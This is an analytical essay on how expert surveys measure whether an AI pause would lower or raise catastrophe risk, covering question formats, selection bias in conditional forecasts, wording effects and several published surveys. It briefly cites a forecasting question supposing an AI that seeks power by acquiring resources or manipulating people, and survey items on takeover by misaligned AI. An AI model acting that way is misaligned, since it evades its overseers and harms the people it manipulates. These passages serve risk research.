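Experts who weigh overhang, displacement and the value of extra time may expect a pause to lower risk, raise it or leave it unchanged. A survey can count how many hold each view only if it lets respondents answer that a pause would raise risk. Some surveys don't, and others ask about a quantity related to D that can have the opposite sign.

### Ten answers to one question

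Suppose ten experts read the same proposal for a pause and each gives a best estimate of D. Their answers are −10, −8, −5, −4, −2, 0, 0, +2, +3 and +5 percentage points. The median is −1 and the mean is −1.9. Five experts expect the pause to lower risk, two expect no change and three expect it to raise risk.

Only one of the ten experts answered within a point of the mean, and three think the pause would do harm. A summary that gave only the mean would omit this disagreement and suggest that experts expect a small benefit.

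Now suppose the question is "By how many points would the pause reduce risk?" and the form accepts only zero or a positive number, so the three who expect harm can't report it. If they enter zero, the mean effect moves from −1.9 to −2.9 points. If they leave the question blank, the mean of the seven remaining answers is −4.1, more than twice the true figure.

The median doesn't reveal the mistake, because it stays at −1 when the three enter zero. Zero, like the answers it replaces, is above −1. A reader who saw every answer might notice that half were zeros, but couldn't tell which of the five people who entered zero expected no effect and which expected harm.

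### What each format can record

Surveys could put the question to these ten people in at least five ways.

| Format | Can it record backfire? | Can it record the size? | Can it record the respondent's own doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed change in probability | Yes | Yes, in points | Only with a further question |
| Paired conditional forecasts | Yes, though the sign can be false | Yes, by subtraction | Only with a further question |
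| Harmful-to-helpful rating | Yes, if the question is about risk | Roughly | No; a middle answer is ambiguous |
| Preferred pace of progress | No | No | No |
| Agreement that a pause should happen | No | No | No; "don't know" may be doubt about the policy |

The most direct format is a **signed change in probability**. A question might read: "By how many percentage points would this pause change the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100? Use a minus sign for a decrease and a plus sign for an increase." People can easily confuse percentage points with percent changes. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a pause would remove a fifth of it should answer −2, but might write −20. If respondents also estimate the risk without a pause, researchers can catch this error, because a 10% risk can't fall by 20 points.

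A best estimate doesn't show how unsure an expert is of the sign, so the survey needs a further question, such as "How likely is it that the pause would raise the risk?" In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts of AI progress and its effects came from differences between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. If opinions about pauses follow the same pattern, a survey that collects only best estimates misses about half of the uncertainty.

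The further question also prevents a common confusion between the share of experts who expect harm and the panel's average estimate of the chance of harm. Three of the ten experts, or 30%, expect harm. Suppose those three each give a 60% chance that the pause would raise risk, the five who expect a benefit each give 30%, and the two at zero each give 40%. The average chance of harm is then 41%.

In a **paired conditional forecast**, respondents give one probability of catastrophe supposing that the pause happens and another supposing that it doesn't, and the researchers subtract one from the other. This shows the starting risk as well as the change, and respondents can report a rise unprompted. The main weakness is that danger may cause a pause as well as be affected by it, so the difference can have the wrong sign.

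Researchers who want to use medians also have to calculate each respondent's change in risk before taking the median. For example, three people might put the risk without a pause at 5%, 20% and 40%, and the risk with one at 8%, 12% and 41% respectively. The median falls from 20% to 12%, an apparent reduction of 8 points. But the individual changes are +3, −8 and +1, so two of the three expect a pause to raise the risk, and the median change is +1. A report that published only the two medians would give the wrong sign for the typical respondent.

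A harmful-to-helpful rating can record the sign for more people than a numerical estimate can, because many people are reluctant to put a number on extinction but can say whether a pause would be "somewhat harmful" or "very helpful". The rating is an imprecise measure of the size of the effect, since one person might call a 1-point reduction in risk "very helpful" and another might save that answer for 10 points.

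The question also has to say what the pause would harm or help. Someone who expects a pause to cut risk by 2 points but delay new medicines by years could reasonably call it harmful overall. The middle of the scale is also ambiguous, because "neither harmful nor helpful" is the natural answer for people who expect no effect, people who expect large effects that cancel out, and people who have no idea. A separate "don't know" option only partly fixes this.

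**Preferred pace of progress.** For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. The researchers chose which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, with five options from "much slower" to "much faster". Their answers were divided, but they concerned hope for the future in general, which includes AI's benefits.

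The researchers also had to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". This assumption makes the question clearer but rules out displacement. Someone who objects to a pause only because of displacement could answer "much slower" and still expect any pause governments could arrange to backfire.

Even without displacement, a respondent's choice of best pace doesn't show how they think a halt would affect risk. A respondent might think the risk is 12% at the current speed, 9% if progress is somewhat slower, and 14% if training stops for a year and then resumes in a rush. They would choose "somewhat slower", although their D for the one-year pause is +2.

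**Agreement that a pause should happen.** *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that asked AI experts and registered US voters what "we" should do about risks from advanced AI. They could choose to accelerate progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down, or pause it indefinitely. Someone who wanted a six-month pause had to choose between slowing down and an indefinite pause, and there was no "don't know" option.

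The survey asked only once how likely human extinction from AI was in the next decade or two, and didn't specify whether there would be a pause. It can therefore show whether people who fear extinction tend to favour stopping, but not whether they think stopping would make extinction less likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accurately describe the answers about stopping as preferences.

An expert may also oppose a pause without expecting it to raise risk. Suppose each of the ten experts supports the pause only if it would lower risk by at least 3 points. Four would support it and six would oppose it. A headline saying that most experts oppose the pause would be true, but only three of those six think it would raise the risk.

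### Why conditional forecasts can show false harm

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event, assuming another has happened. Governments are more likely to pause when AI already looks dangerous, so learning that they had paused could raise your estimate of the risk even if you think the pause itself lowers it.

Suppose 20% of possible worlds are alarming, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if nobody pauses, and governments pause in half of them. The other 80% are calm, with a 5% risk, and governments pause in only 5% of those. In both kinds of world, a pause cuts the risk by a fifth, to 24% and 4%. Here is what would happen on average in 10,000 such worlds:

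| Kind of world | Pause? | Number of worlds | Risk in each | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Yes | 1,000 | 24% | 240 |
| Alarming | No | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Calm | Yes | 400 | 4% | 16 |
| Calm | No | 7,600 | 5% | 380 |

A pause lowers risk in every one of these worlds where it happens. But 256 of the 1,400 worlds with a pause end in catastrophe, a risk of 18.3%, compared with 680 of the 8,600 worlds without one, a risk of 7.9%. A forecaster who reasoned perfectly would give these two probabilities, and a researcher who subtracted them would wrongly report that a pause raises risk by 10.4 points.

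The error arises because about 71% of the worlds with a pause are alarming, compared with about 12% of those without one. Statisticians call this selection. In this example it is so strong that a pause would have to cut the risk by about 65% before the comparison showed any benefit, so a pause that halved the risk would still look harmful.

The true effect is the difference in risk between the same worlds with and without a pause. If nobody paused in any world, overall risk would be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If everybody paused in every world, it would be 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 4% = 8%, so D is −2 points.

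Selection can also make a pause look helpful when it has no effect. Suppose half of all worlds have competent governments and a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the other half have incompetent governments and a 25% risk. Competent governments pause half the time, incompetent ones pause 10% of the time, and pausing never changes the risk. The risk is then 8.3% given a pause and 17.9% given none, so pausing appears to lower the risk by 9.5 percentage points. A reader who knows only the two conditional forecasts can't tell how much of the difference is due to selection, or even whether selection makes pausing look better or worse than it is.

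### A study that asked for updates

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used conditional forecasts to find questions whose answers would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), and wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction forecast would change if it did or didn't happen.

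For this purpose, a forecast should reflect everything the event would reveal. One question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to disable or destroy an AI at a cost of more than $5 million after it seeks power, for instance by acquiring resources or manipulating people. A forecaster who learned that this had happened could reasonably raise their estimate of extinction risk because it would show that AI systems do seek power, even if destroying the AI had not increased the danger.

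The study also scored a question about restrictions on computing power, taken from a popular forecasting platform, at 0.13% of the maximum for informativeness. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, received 6.34%. The score combines how likely an event is with how much it would change a forecast, so a low score could mean that the superforecasters thought restrictions were unlikely, that restrictions would change their forecasts little, or both. The score also measures only the size of the expected change, without showing whether the forecast would rise or fall. The result therefore doesn't show that these forecasters expected restrictions to leave the risk unchanged.

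### Wordings that reduce the error

A question can reduce selection by breaking the connection between the danger and the decision to pause. These four wordings do this in different ways:

1. **A coin toss.** "On 1 January 2028, a fair coin decides whether the pause described above begins. What is the probability of catastrophe by 2100 if it lands heads and the pause begins? What is it if it lands tails and there is no pause?"
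2. **The same past.** "Imagine two worlds that are identical until 1 January 2028. The pause begins in one and not in the other. Give the probability of catastrophe in each."
3. **Separate scenarios.** "Suppose that AI has already caused a major accident. What is the risk with the pause, and what is it without? Now suppose that there has been no such accident. How likely is each situation?"
4. **The missing pause.** "Suppose that governments have imposed the pause. What is the risk now, and what would it have been if they had not?"

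In the example with 10,000 worlds, a forecaster can't learn from the coin whether the world is alarming, so the answers would be 8% with the pause and 10% without it. The second wording gives the same result. If the two scenarios in the third wording matched the alarming and calm worlds, the answers would show that the pause lowers risk by 6 points in alarming worlds and by 1 point in calm ones. The weighted average is again a reduction of 2 points, and the researchers can also see where the pause helps most.

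The fourth wording gives a different effect, −4.6 points. In worlds where governments do pause, the risk is 18.3%, and without the pause it would have been 22.9%. The effect is larger under this wording because governments mostly pause in the worlds with the most risk to remove. Someone considering a pause now, before knowing how alarming AI will become, should use −2. Someone assessing the pauses that governments would choose should use −4.6. A survey question has to specify which effect respondents should estimate.

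A pause started by a coin toss might have little public support, so respondents might expect people to evade it. The question should therefore specify the level of support and enforcement, or tell respondents to judge this for themselves. Respondents may also ignore an unfamiliar instruction and answer as if the pause had followed a disaster. Researchers can check for this by testing the wording on a small group and asking them to explain how they reached their answers.

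### How much wording changes answers about AI risk

Grace and colleagues varied the wording of several questions and assigned the versions at random, so large differences between the answers were unlikely to be because one version reached more worried people.

In one comparison, researchers forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some named the year by which they thought this had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. Others saw fixed dates and gave a probability for each. The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second.

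The gap between tasks and occupations was even larger. The forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same achievement, but only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and those who answered about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver.

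The survey also had three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as the group asked the general question. If a survey used the general wording for a world without a pause and the loss-of-control wording for a world with one, it might find that a pause raised the median risk by 5 points, even if every respondent thought a pause would have no effect. Paired questions need identical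 wording except for the pause.

Changes to a survey question do not always affect the answers. When Grace and colleagues added work on bias in AI models to their examples of safety research, researchers' views on how much society should prioritise such research did not change significantly.

The most extreme framing effect they cite comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others at the Forecasting Research Institute. College graduates who answered with a percentage gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median for AI was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

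The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which had the effect. Grace and colleagues suspect that AI researchers would be less susceptible because they know the subject and have more training with numbers. But even a much smaller effect would be a serious problem for estimates of D, because a format that produces very low starting risks also limits the benefit people can report.

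The sign of D may be more robust than its size, which depends on how high a respondent thinks the risk is to begin with. Someone who thinks a pause would remove a fifth of the risk would report a D of −0.4 percentage points if they put the risk without a pause at 2%, but a drop of less than a millionth of a point if they put it at 1 in 30 million. The sign and the fraction are the same in both cases. A survey could therefore ask about the proportional change as well as the change in points, and compare people's answers.

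The order of the questions may matter too, because a person who has just thought about extinction might be more willing to support a pause. The polling company YouGov noted that one of its polls on AI and the end of humanity asked about a pause in AI research before raising AI as a possible cause of humanity's end, while another asked about the pause afterwards. It also noted other differences between the polls, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of order. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, everyone rated the likelihood and impact of 18 AI dangers before choosing a policy. Asking a random half of respondents the policy question first would have shown whether the order made a difference.

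The available answers can also suggest what a reasonable person would think. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that, in a question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, even the slow scenario describes an AI close to human-level general intelligence. Respondents who expected less had no matching choice and might have taken the slow scenario as a baseline. The essay doesn't test this with other scenarios, but a pause survey whose options ran from "greatly reduces risk" to "no effect" would have the same problem.

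### A forecast about other people's answers

The same LEAP question was also misread in a more basic way. The report first said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. But the experts had answered "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, so the 23% was a predicted share of votes, not the probability of rapid progress.

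The forum writer titotal works through the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose someone believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of recognising it if it happens and a 20% chance of wrongly declaring it if it doesn't. The probability that the panel declares progress rapid is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above the person's own 23%. The form asked for a third quantity, the percentage of panelists. The best answer to that depends on how the organisers score it. In this example, it is about 35% under the rule the panel used and 20% under another common rule.

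One superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others may have done the same. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't show which question each person thought they were answering.

The Institute asked in this way because it wanted forecasts that it could later score, and people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Karger also argued that a stubborn person's prediction about their peers is useful, because it separates that person's opinion from the group's. He said the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate them.

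Researchers who study pauses will face the same temptation more strongly, because nobody can observe the world both with and without a given pause, so nobody can score an estimate of D directly. They could ask instead what share of experts will say in 2035 that the pause lowered risk. But a person might firmly believe that a pause would help and still answer 50%, because they expect experts to go on disagreeing. The solution that titotal proposes for LEAP would work here too. Researchers would first ask for the person's own view, then ask separately what the panel will say. They could then score the second answer without mistaking it for the person's own view.

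### What a report should publish

When answers have different signs, a report should first give the number of answers below, at and above zero, so that readers don't mistake a small average for agreement. For the ten experts, the report could read, "Five expected the pause to lower risk, two expected no change and three expected it to raise risk. The median change was −1 point, the mean was −1.9, and answers ranged from −10 to +5."

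It should also publish:

- the full distribution of answers, with each person's risk without a pause beside their estimate of D;
- each person's own probability that the pause would raise risk;
- the number who skipped the question or answered "don't know", kept separate from those who answered zero;
- the exact wording, the order of the questions and the text of the proposal.

The full distribution matters because very different panels can have the same average. If all ten experts had answered −1.9, the mean would be unchanged, but nobody would expect harm. A chart of individual answers also shows whether a few people determine the mean. Without the expert who answered −10, the mean of the other nine would be −1.

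If the ten experts were a random sample from a large profession and three expected harm, the share of the whole profession expecting harm could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Most expert panels aren't random samples, so the real uncertainty is greater. With so few people, "three of ten" is less misleading than "30% of experts".

Respondents' written reasons are also worth publishing, and they may be the most useful item. Two people who answer +3 might fear different things, one a rush to resume training and the other the loss of a careful company's lead. A pause that ended gradually could reassure the first person but not the second. Reasons also help explain answers of zero, and can reveal that someone misread the question or imagined a pause that followed a disaster. Collecting them on a large scale is feasible, since Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of explanation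 from LEAP participants.

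## How experts and forecasters have answered

The most direct question is how many percentage points a pause would raise or lower the probability of catastrophe. The best-known surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists contain no published answers to it, though someone may have asked it in a smaller or less well-known study. Unless such a study exists, there is no distribution of D to examine, and it remains unclear how many experts expect a pause to raise the risk.

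A few individuals have given estimates. The commenter on Christiano's essay who expected a strong treaty to cut the risk from about 60% to about 50% in effect estimated D at −10. Greenblatt's comparison of plans is also one person's judgment, and the plans he compares differ in more than speed. Groups of experts have answered questions less directly related to D. They have forecast some consequences of AI policies, considered which goals are worth pursuing, and said how fast they would like AI to progress.

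### A workshop that compared policies

In spring 2023, soon after the pause letter, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for about 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI or AI policy. The organisers wanted to identify the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, which is close to asking for D.

They began with four descriptions of the world in 2030, which differed in how quickly AI became powerful, how many developers led the field, and whether labs and countries cooperated. The specialists listed and ranked developments that could make each outcome more likely. For the top twenty or so, they looked for US government policies and agreements between labs that might make a difference. Small teams then gave probabilities for questions based on this work.

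In one comparison, on AI hardware policies, participants forecast whether more than 10 actors would be at the forefront in 2030. An actor counted if it had carried out a training run within a factor of ten of the run that produced transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Metaculus compares two median forecasts, 51% and 68%.

A difference of 17 points would matter for a pause, because inspectors can watch a few developers more easily than many. But the number of developers doesn't determine the sign of D. Having fewer developers could make an agreement easier to reach but also concentrate power. Metaculus acknowledges that hardware policies have other important effects, which the workshop did not address.

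The samples were also small, with five or six participants answering each question on average. Suppose five people gave 30%, 40%, 51%, 68% and 80%. If the person who said 40% had said 75% instead, the median would rise from 51% to 68%, which is the entire difference in the hardware comparison. Metaculus describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", so further discussion could easily have changed them.

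One of the four scenarios was a lasting pause, which the organisers called "Pause Perdures". The group working on it wrote a story of how it might come about:

- OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025.
- In 2026, terrorists use a model of that strength to hack the email and security cameras of politicians in several countries. They release a mixture of real and faked blackmail material, which leads to resignations, suicides and an assassination.
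- An Interpol task force uncovers the campaign, and the news coverage persuades governments to cooperate.
- The United States leads the world towards a treaty that bans training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. China resists at first, then complies because its access to AI chips depends on taking part.
- Governments require chips that they can track and shut down remotely.

In this scenario, China is at least five years behind, and only four organisations, including the US government, can train a model as strong as GPT-5. These conditions have little to do with the pause, but they would make it unusually easy to enforce. The scenario also begins with a disaster, so comparing its risk with that of a scenario where countries race would combine the effect of the pause with the effects of a weak China, a small industry and frightened governments.

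The workshop's scenario no longer matches reality. OpenAI did release GPT-5 in August 2025, but by August 2026 AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at months, not years. Forecasts about the scenario's pause would therefore be a poor guide to a pause today. The Future of Life Institute had also published the pause letter only weeks before the workshop, though the timing doesn't show that the letter influenced anyone's forecasts.

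### A survey of governance specialists

In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed people who were more likely to have thought about the sign of D. It sent the survey to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist perspective, meaning one that gives great weight to future generations, and received 107 responses (47%). Open Philanthropy commissioned the project to address the field's lack of "strategic clarity", a problem Muehlhauser had described in his reports on grantmaking.

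The survey was about intermediate goals for reducing extreme AI risk. Rethink Priorities defined these as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Its example from global health was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Slowing frontier development would fit the definition.

A judgment about such a goal would be closer to D than a general preference for slower AI would be, because the goal is meant to reduce risk. It could still differ from D. A specialist who thinks a pause would greatly reduce risk might rate it poorly as something to work on because they think no one could bring it about. Another might rate it well, despite expecting only a slight reduction in risk, if they think a small grant could make a pause much more likely.

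The public announcement of the survey gives its design and response rate but none of its results. People first had to request access to the summary, and Rethink Priorities says it approved every request, generally within a day. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because it had reached the limit on how many people it could add individually. Readers must still follow a policy on sharing the findings.

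The answers may also be out of date, because the specialists gave them before GPT-4 and the pause letter. In the few years up to October 2023, Karnofsky, who knew the subject well, came to favour a halt, so others in the field may have changed their minds too.

### How fast AI researchers want progress to be

The largest body of public data concerns the speed of progress. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in October 2023, and 675 of them answered a question about which pace of progress would make them most optimistic (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

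AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results for the same topic but combines the two "faster" answers.

| Preferred rate of progress | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | About 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
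| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | Not given separately |
| Much faster | 15.6% | Not given separately |
| **Slower, total** | **34.7%** | **34%** |
| **Faster, total** | **38.4%** | **34%** |

In 2023, slightly more researchers preferred faster progress than slower. The gap was 3.7 percentage points, with a sampling error of about plus or minus 6 points for 675 answers, so the two views may have been equally common among researchers. The difference was larger at the extremes, where about 105 people chose "much faster" and about 32 chose "much slower".

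The 2024 figures are less certain. Portfolio reports three totals that add up to 97%, and rounding to the nearest percent can't account for all of the missing 3 points. It also doesn't report how many people answered this question. If the fraction was about the same as in 2023, around 380 of the 1,580 respondents in the analysis would have answered it.

On that assumption, the rise in "much slower" from about 5% to 9% is probably more than chance, because the sampling error on the change would be about 3 points. The fall in support for faster progress could easily be chance, and the total preferring slower progress hardly changed. Some researchers who would once have chosen "somewhat slower" may now prefer "much slower", but AI Impacts surveyed different people each time, so the totals can't show whether they switched.

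"Current speed" may also have meant something different by December 2024. If AI progress had sped up between the surveys, a researcher who wanted the 2023 pace both times would have answered "current speed" in the first and "somewhat slower" in the second. A trend in these answers could therefore reflect changes in the pace of AI as well as changes in opinion.

None of the five answers corresponds to a pause. One year without progress followed by four years at the usual pace comes to 80% of normal progress over five years, which a respondent might call "somewhat slower", even though a halt to frontier training sounds like "much slower". If developers caught up completely afterwards, the average speed over the five years wouldn't change.

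Researchers also have many reasons for wanting AI to go faster or slower, so their preferred pace doesn't show whether they think a pause would lower catastrophe risk. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. Someone might therefore want slower progress mainly because of deepfakes, but think that a pause wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction.

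According to its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud while they answer, and it keeps nearly all the wording the same between surveys. These precautions make it more likely that respondents understood the question about pace, so the division of opinion is probably real.

### What researchers think about the steps in the argument

The 2023 survey also asked about matters that affect D, though not for D itself. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if it had received half as much of a given input or, for computing, if costs had fallen half as far. Researchers thought the smaller fall in computing costs would have held AI back the most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms the least.

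If they are right, a pause that limits chips would delay dangerous AI more than one that limits research. But estimates for every input varied widely, and many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that some misunderstood the question. The question also concerned ten years of scarcity, not a sudden halt followed by a restart.

Other answers are relevant to whether researchers would need the extra time. After reading Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in AI, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in the field. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users of leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Safety research had much broader support than slower progress. In 2023, 70% thought society should give safety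 research higher priority, and Portfolio reports 72% for 2024.

These answers support the premise that present methods fall short, but leave open whether a pause would fix that. Twice as many researchers wanted more safety research as wanted slower AI, so many must have wanted more safety work without a slowdown. Some of them might think, as Belrose does, that a pause would hinder the research. Others might expect a pause to help, but not enough to justify the delay.

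Researchers were also divided about how suddenly AI might advance. AI Impacts described the argument that AI systems doing most research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 people who answered, 29% thought it likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Expecting a sudden acceleration could move someone's view of D in either direction, because it gives them more reason to prepare beforehand but also more reason to fear that a rival could use a pause to reach that point first.

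### Smaller surveys about slowing or stopping

In October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, reports that almost four in ten thought developers should slow work on the most advanced systems. Even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random, a sample this small would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

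This survey was taken after the OpenAI break-ins and Amodei's first essay, but it doesn't clearly show how the events of 2026 affected opinion. The share is only slightly above the 34% who preferred slower progress in December 2024, and the two surveys used different questions and different respondents. Someone who wanted to slow only "the most advanced" systems could also have wanted AI in general to continue at its current speed.

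In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, voters favoured slower AI development than experts did, and rated its dangers as more likely and more severe. This suggests that people who fear AI more also want more caution, but the two groups differ in many other ways, such as how much they know about AI and whether their careers depend on it.

People signed the 2023 pause letter for various reasons, so a signature is not clear evidence that the signer thought a pause would lower risk. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts' motives, participants rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5, including that an AI moratorium is necessary and that one will happen. The separate ratings make it easier to distinguish someone who thinks a moratorium is necessary but won't happen from someone who opposes it.

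Even so, agreeing that a moratorium is necessary isn't the same as estimating D. Signatories are also especially unlikely to think a pause would raise catastrophe risk, since anyone who thought so had a reason not to sign. A study of signatories can help explain why supporters want a pause, but it can't measure how divided experts are as a whole.

### Leaders in AI safety

In February 2026, attendees at a summit for leaders in existential risk work completed a survey, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

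These figures include risks other than AI. The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent said most of their estimate came from things like nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

Respondents to the survey rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less of their resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by people using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78 on average, while takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. The survey had no questions about whether a pause would lower or raise the risk, or whether respondents supported one.

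These leaders were judging where additional resources should go, so the second score doesn't mean that they thought misaligned AI was harmless or opposed slowing it down. A problem can be very serious and already receive a large share of the field's attention. One respondent wrote that a slowdown, pause or moratorium deserved its own category and should get "much more". That person thought it would be hard to achieve but that the full-speed alternatives looked fragile.

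The high score for takeover by people also matters for D. Some of these leaders may expect a pause to lower the risk from misaligned AI but raise the risk from people who control it, and a follow-up survey that asked about only one of these risks would miss what they expect for the other.

### Panels, markets and informal polls

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could ask the same experts the same question about pauses over time, but the results Portfolio reports concern the speed and spread of AI. For example, experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts.

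A panel member who expects rapid AI progress won't necessarily think that slowing it would help. The pace that panel members expect is therefore even weaker evidence than the pace they prefer of whether they think a pause would lower or raise catastrophe risk.

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets, such as Metaculus and Manifold, can ask whether governments will impose a pause by a certain date and later check the answer, but such a forecast measures a pause's feasibility, not its effect on catastrophe risk. Estimating D from two conditional market prices would have the same selection problem as any other pair of conditional forecasts.

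A market on extinction also can't reward traders who correctly bet that it will happen. If the true probability is 20%, a contract that pays a dollar after extinction should cost about 20 cents. But a trader who buys it for 10 cents could never spend the dollar, so has no reason to push the price up. Prices would probably be too low both with and without a pause, so the difference between them would understate the pause's effect. A market on a milder outcome, such as an AI accident that kills 10,000 people, would avoid this problem, but a pause could affect that risk differently from the risk of extinction.

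A different weakness of polls on forums and at talks is that participants choose whether to take part. The audience in Kokotajlo's show of hands also never said whether they thought a pause would raise or lower risk.

### How the groups compare

These surveys reached quite different people. The table lists those for which the number of respondents is clear.

| Who answered | When | Number | Share of those invited | What they were asked about |
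|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance specialists (Rethink Priorities) | Late 2022 | 107 | 47% | Intermediate goals |
| Forecasters and specialists (Metaculus) | Spring 2023 | About 20 | Not given | Developments and policies |
| Authors at leading AI venues (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | 2,778 (675 on pace) | 15% | Preferred pace, extinction risk |
| Authors at leading AI venues (Portfolio) | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% responded | Preferred pace, extinction risk |
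| Leaders in work on existential risk | February 2026 | 59 | Not given | Extinction risk, resources |
| Published AI researchers (Playtech) | October 2026 | 103 | Not given | Slowing advanced systems |

The two AI Impacts surveys come closest to representing AI researchers as a whole. AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading conferences and journals, and its invitations described the survey only vaguely so that people worried about AI wouldn't be especially likely to reply. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, but seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes.

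AI Impacts thinks researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies have been publishing less at these venues. These researchers know the most powerful models best, but a pause could also affect their jobs and shares. It isn't clear whether including more of them would raise or lower the proportion of respondents who expect a pause to help.

Surveys of specialists face the opposite problem, because many people enter the field after concluding that AI is very dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, shows how recruitment can add to this selection effect. Participants needed either a record of research contributions or at least two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI lab or a safety organisation. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through nominations by colleagues, and 163 of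 them completed the survey. The rest came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form.

That is a reasonable way to find people who know about the risks, but in a survey on pauses it would let campaigners on either side volunteer. The mix of recruits could then determine the headline result. Suppose 70% of safety specialists and 40% of other AI researchers expect a pause to lower risk. In a panel made up of three-quarters specialists, 62.5% would expect lower risk. With one-quarter specialists, the figure would be 47.5%, though both results would accurately describe the people surveyed.

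Experts and the public differ even more on some questions. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Public support for slowing AI is therefore a poor substitute for expert opinion about D, though it is relevant to whether a government could pass a pause.

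All of these surveys except the Cybernews poll came before July 2026. Portfolio notes that the 2024 data were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. They can't show how researchers responded to the break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs, or to the companies' own pauses.

### Whether people who fear AI more want it slower

None of these surveys has published answers on whether a pause would lower or raise catastrophe risk, so nobody can use them to check whether people who think catastrophe is more probable also tend to expect a pause to help. Some of the data do allow a weaker test, which is whether people who fear AI more also tend to want slower development.

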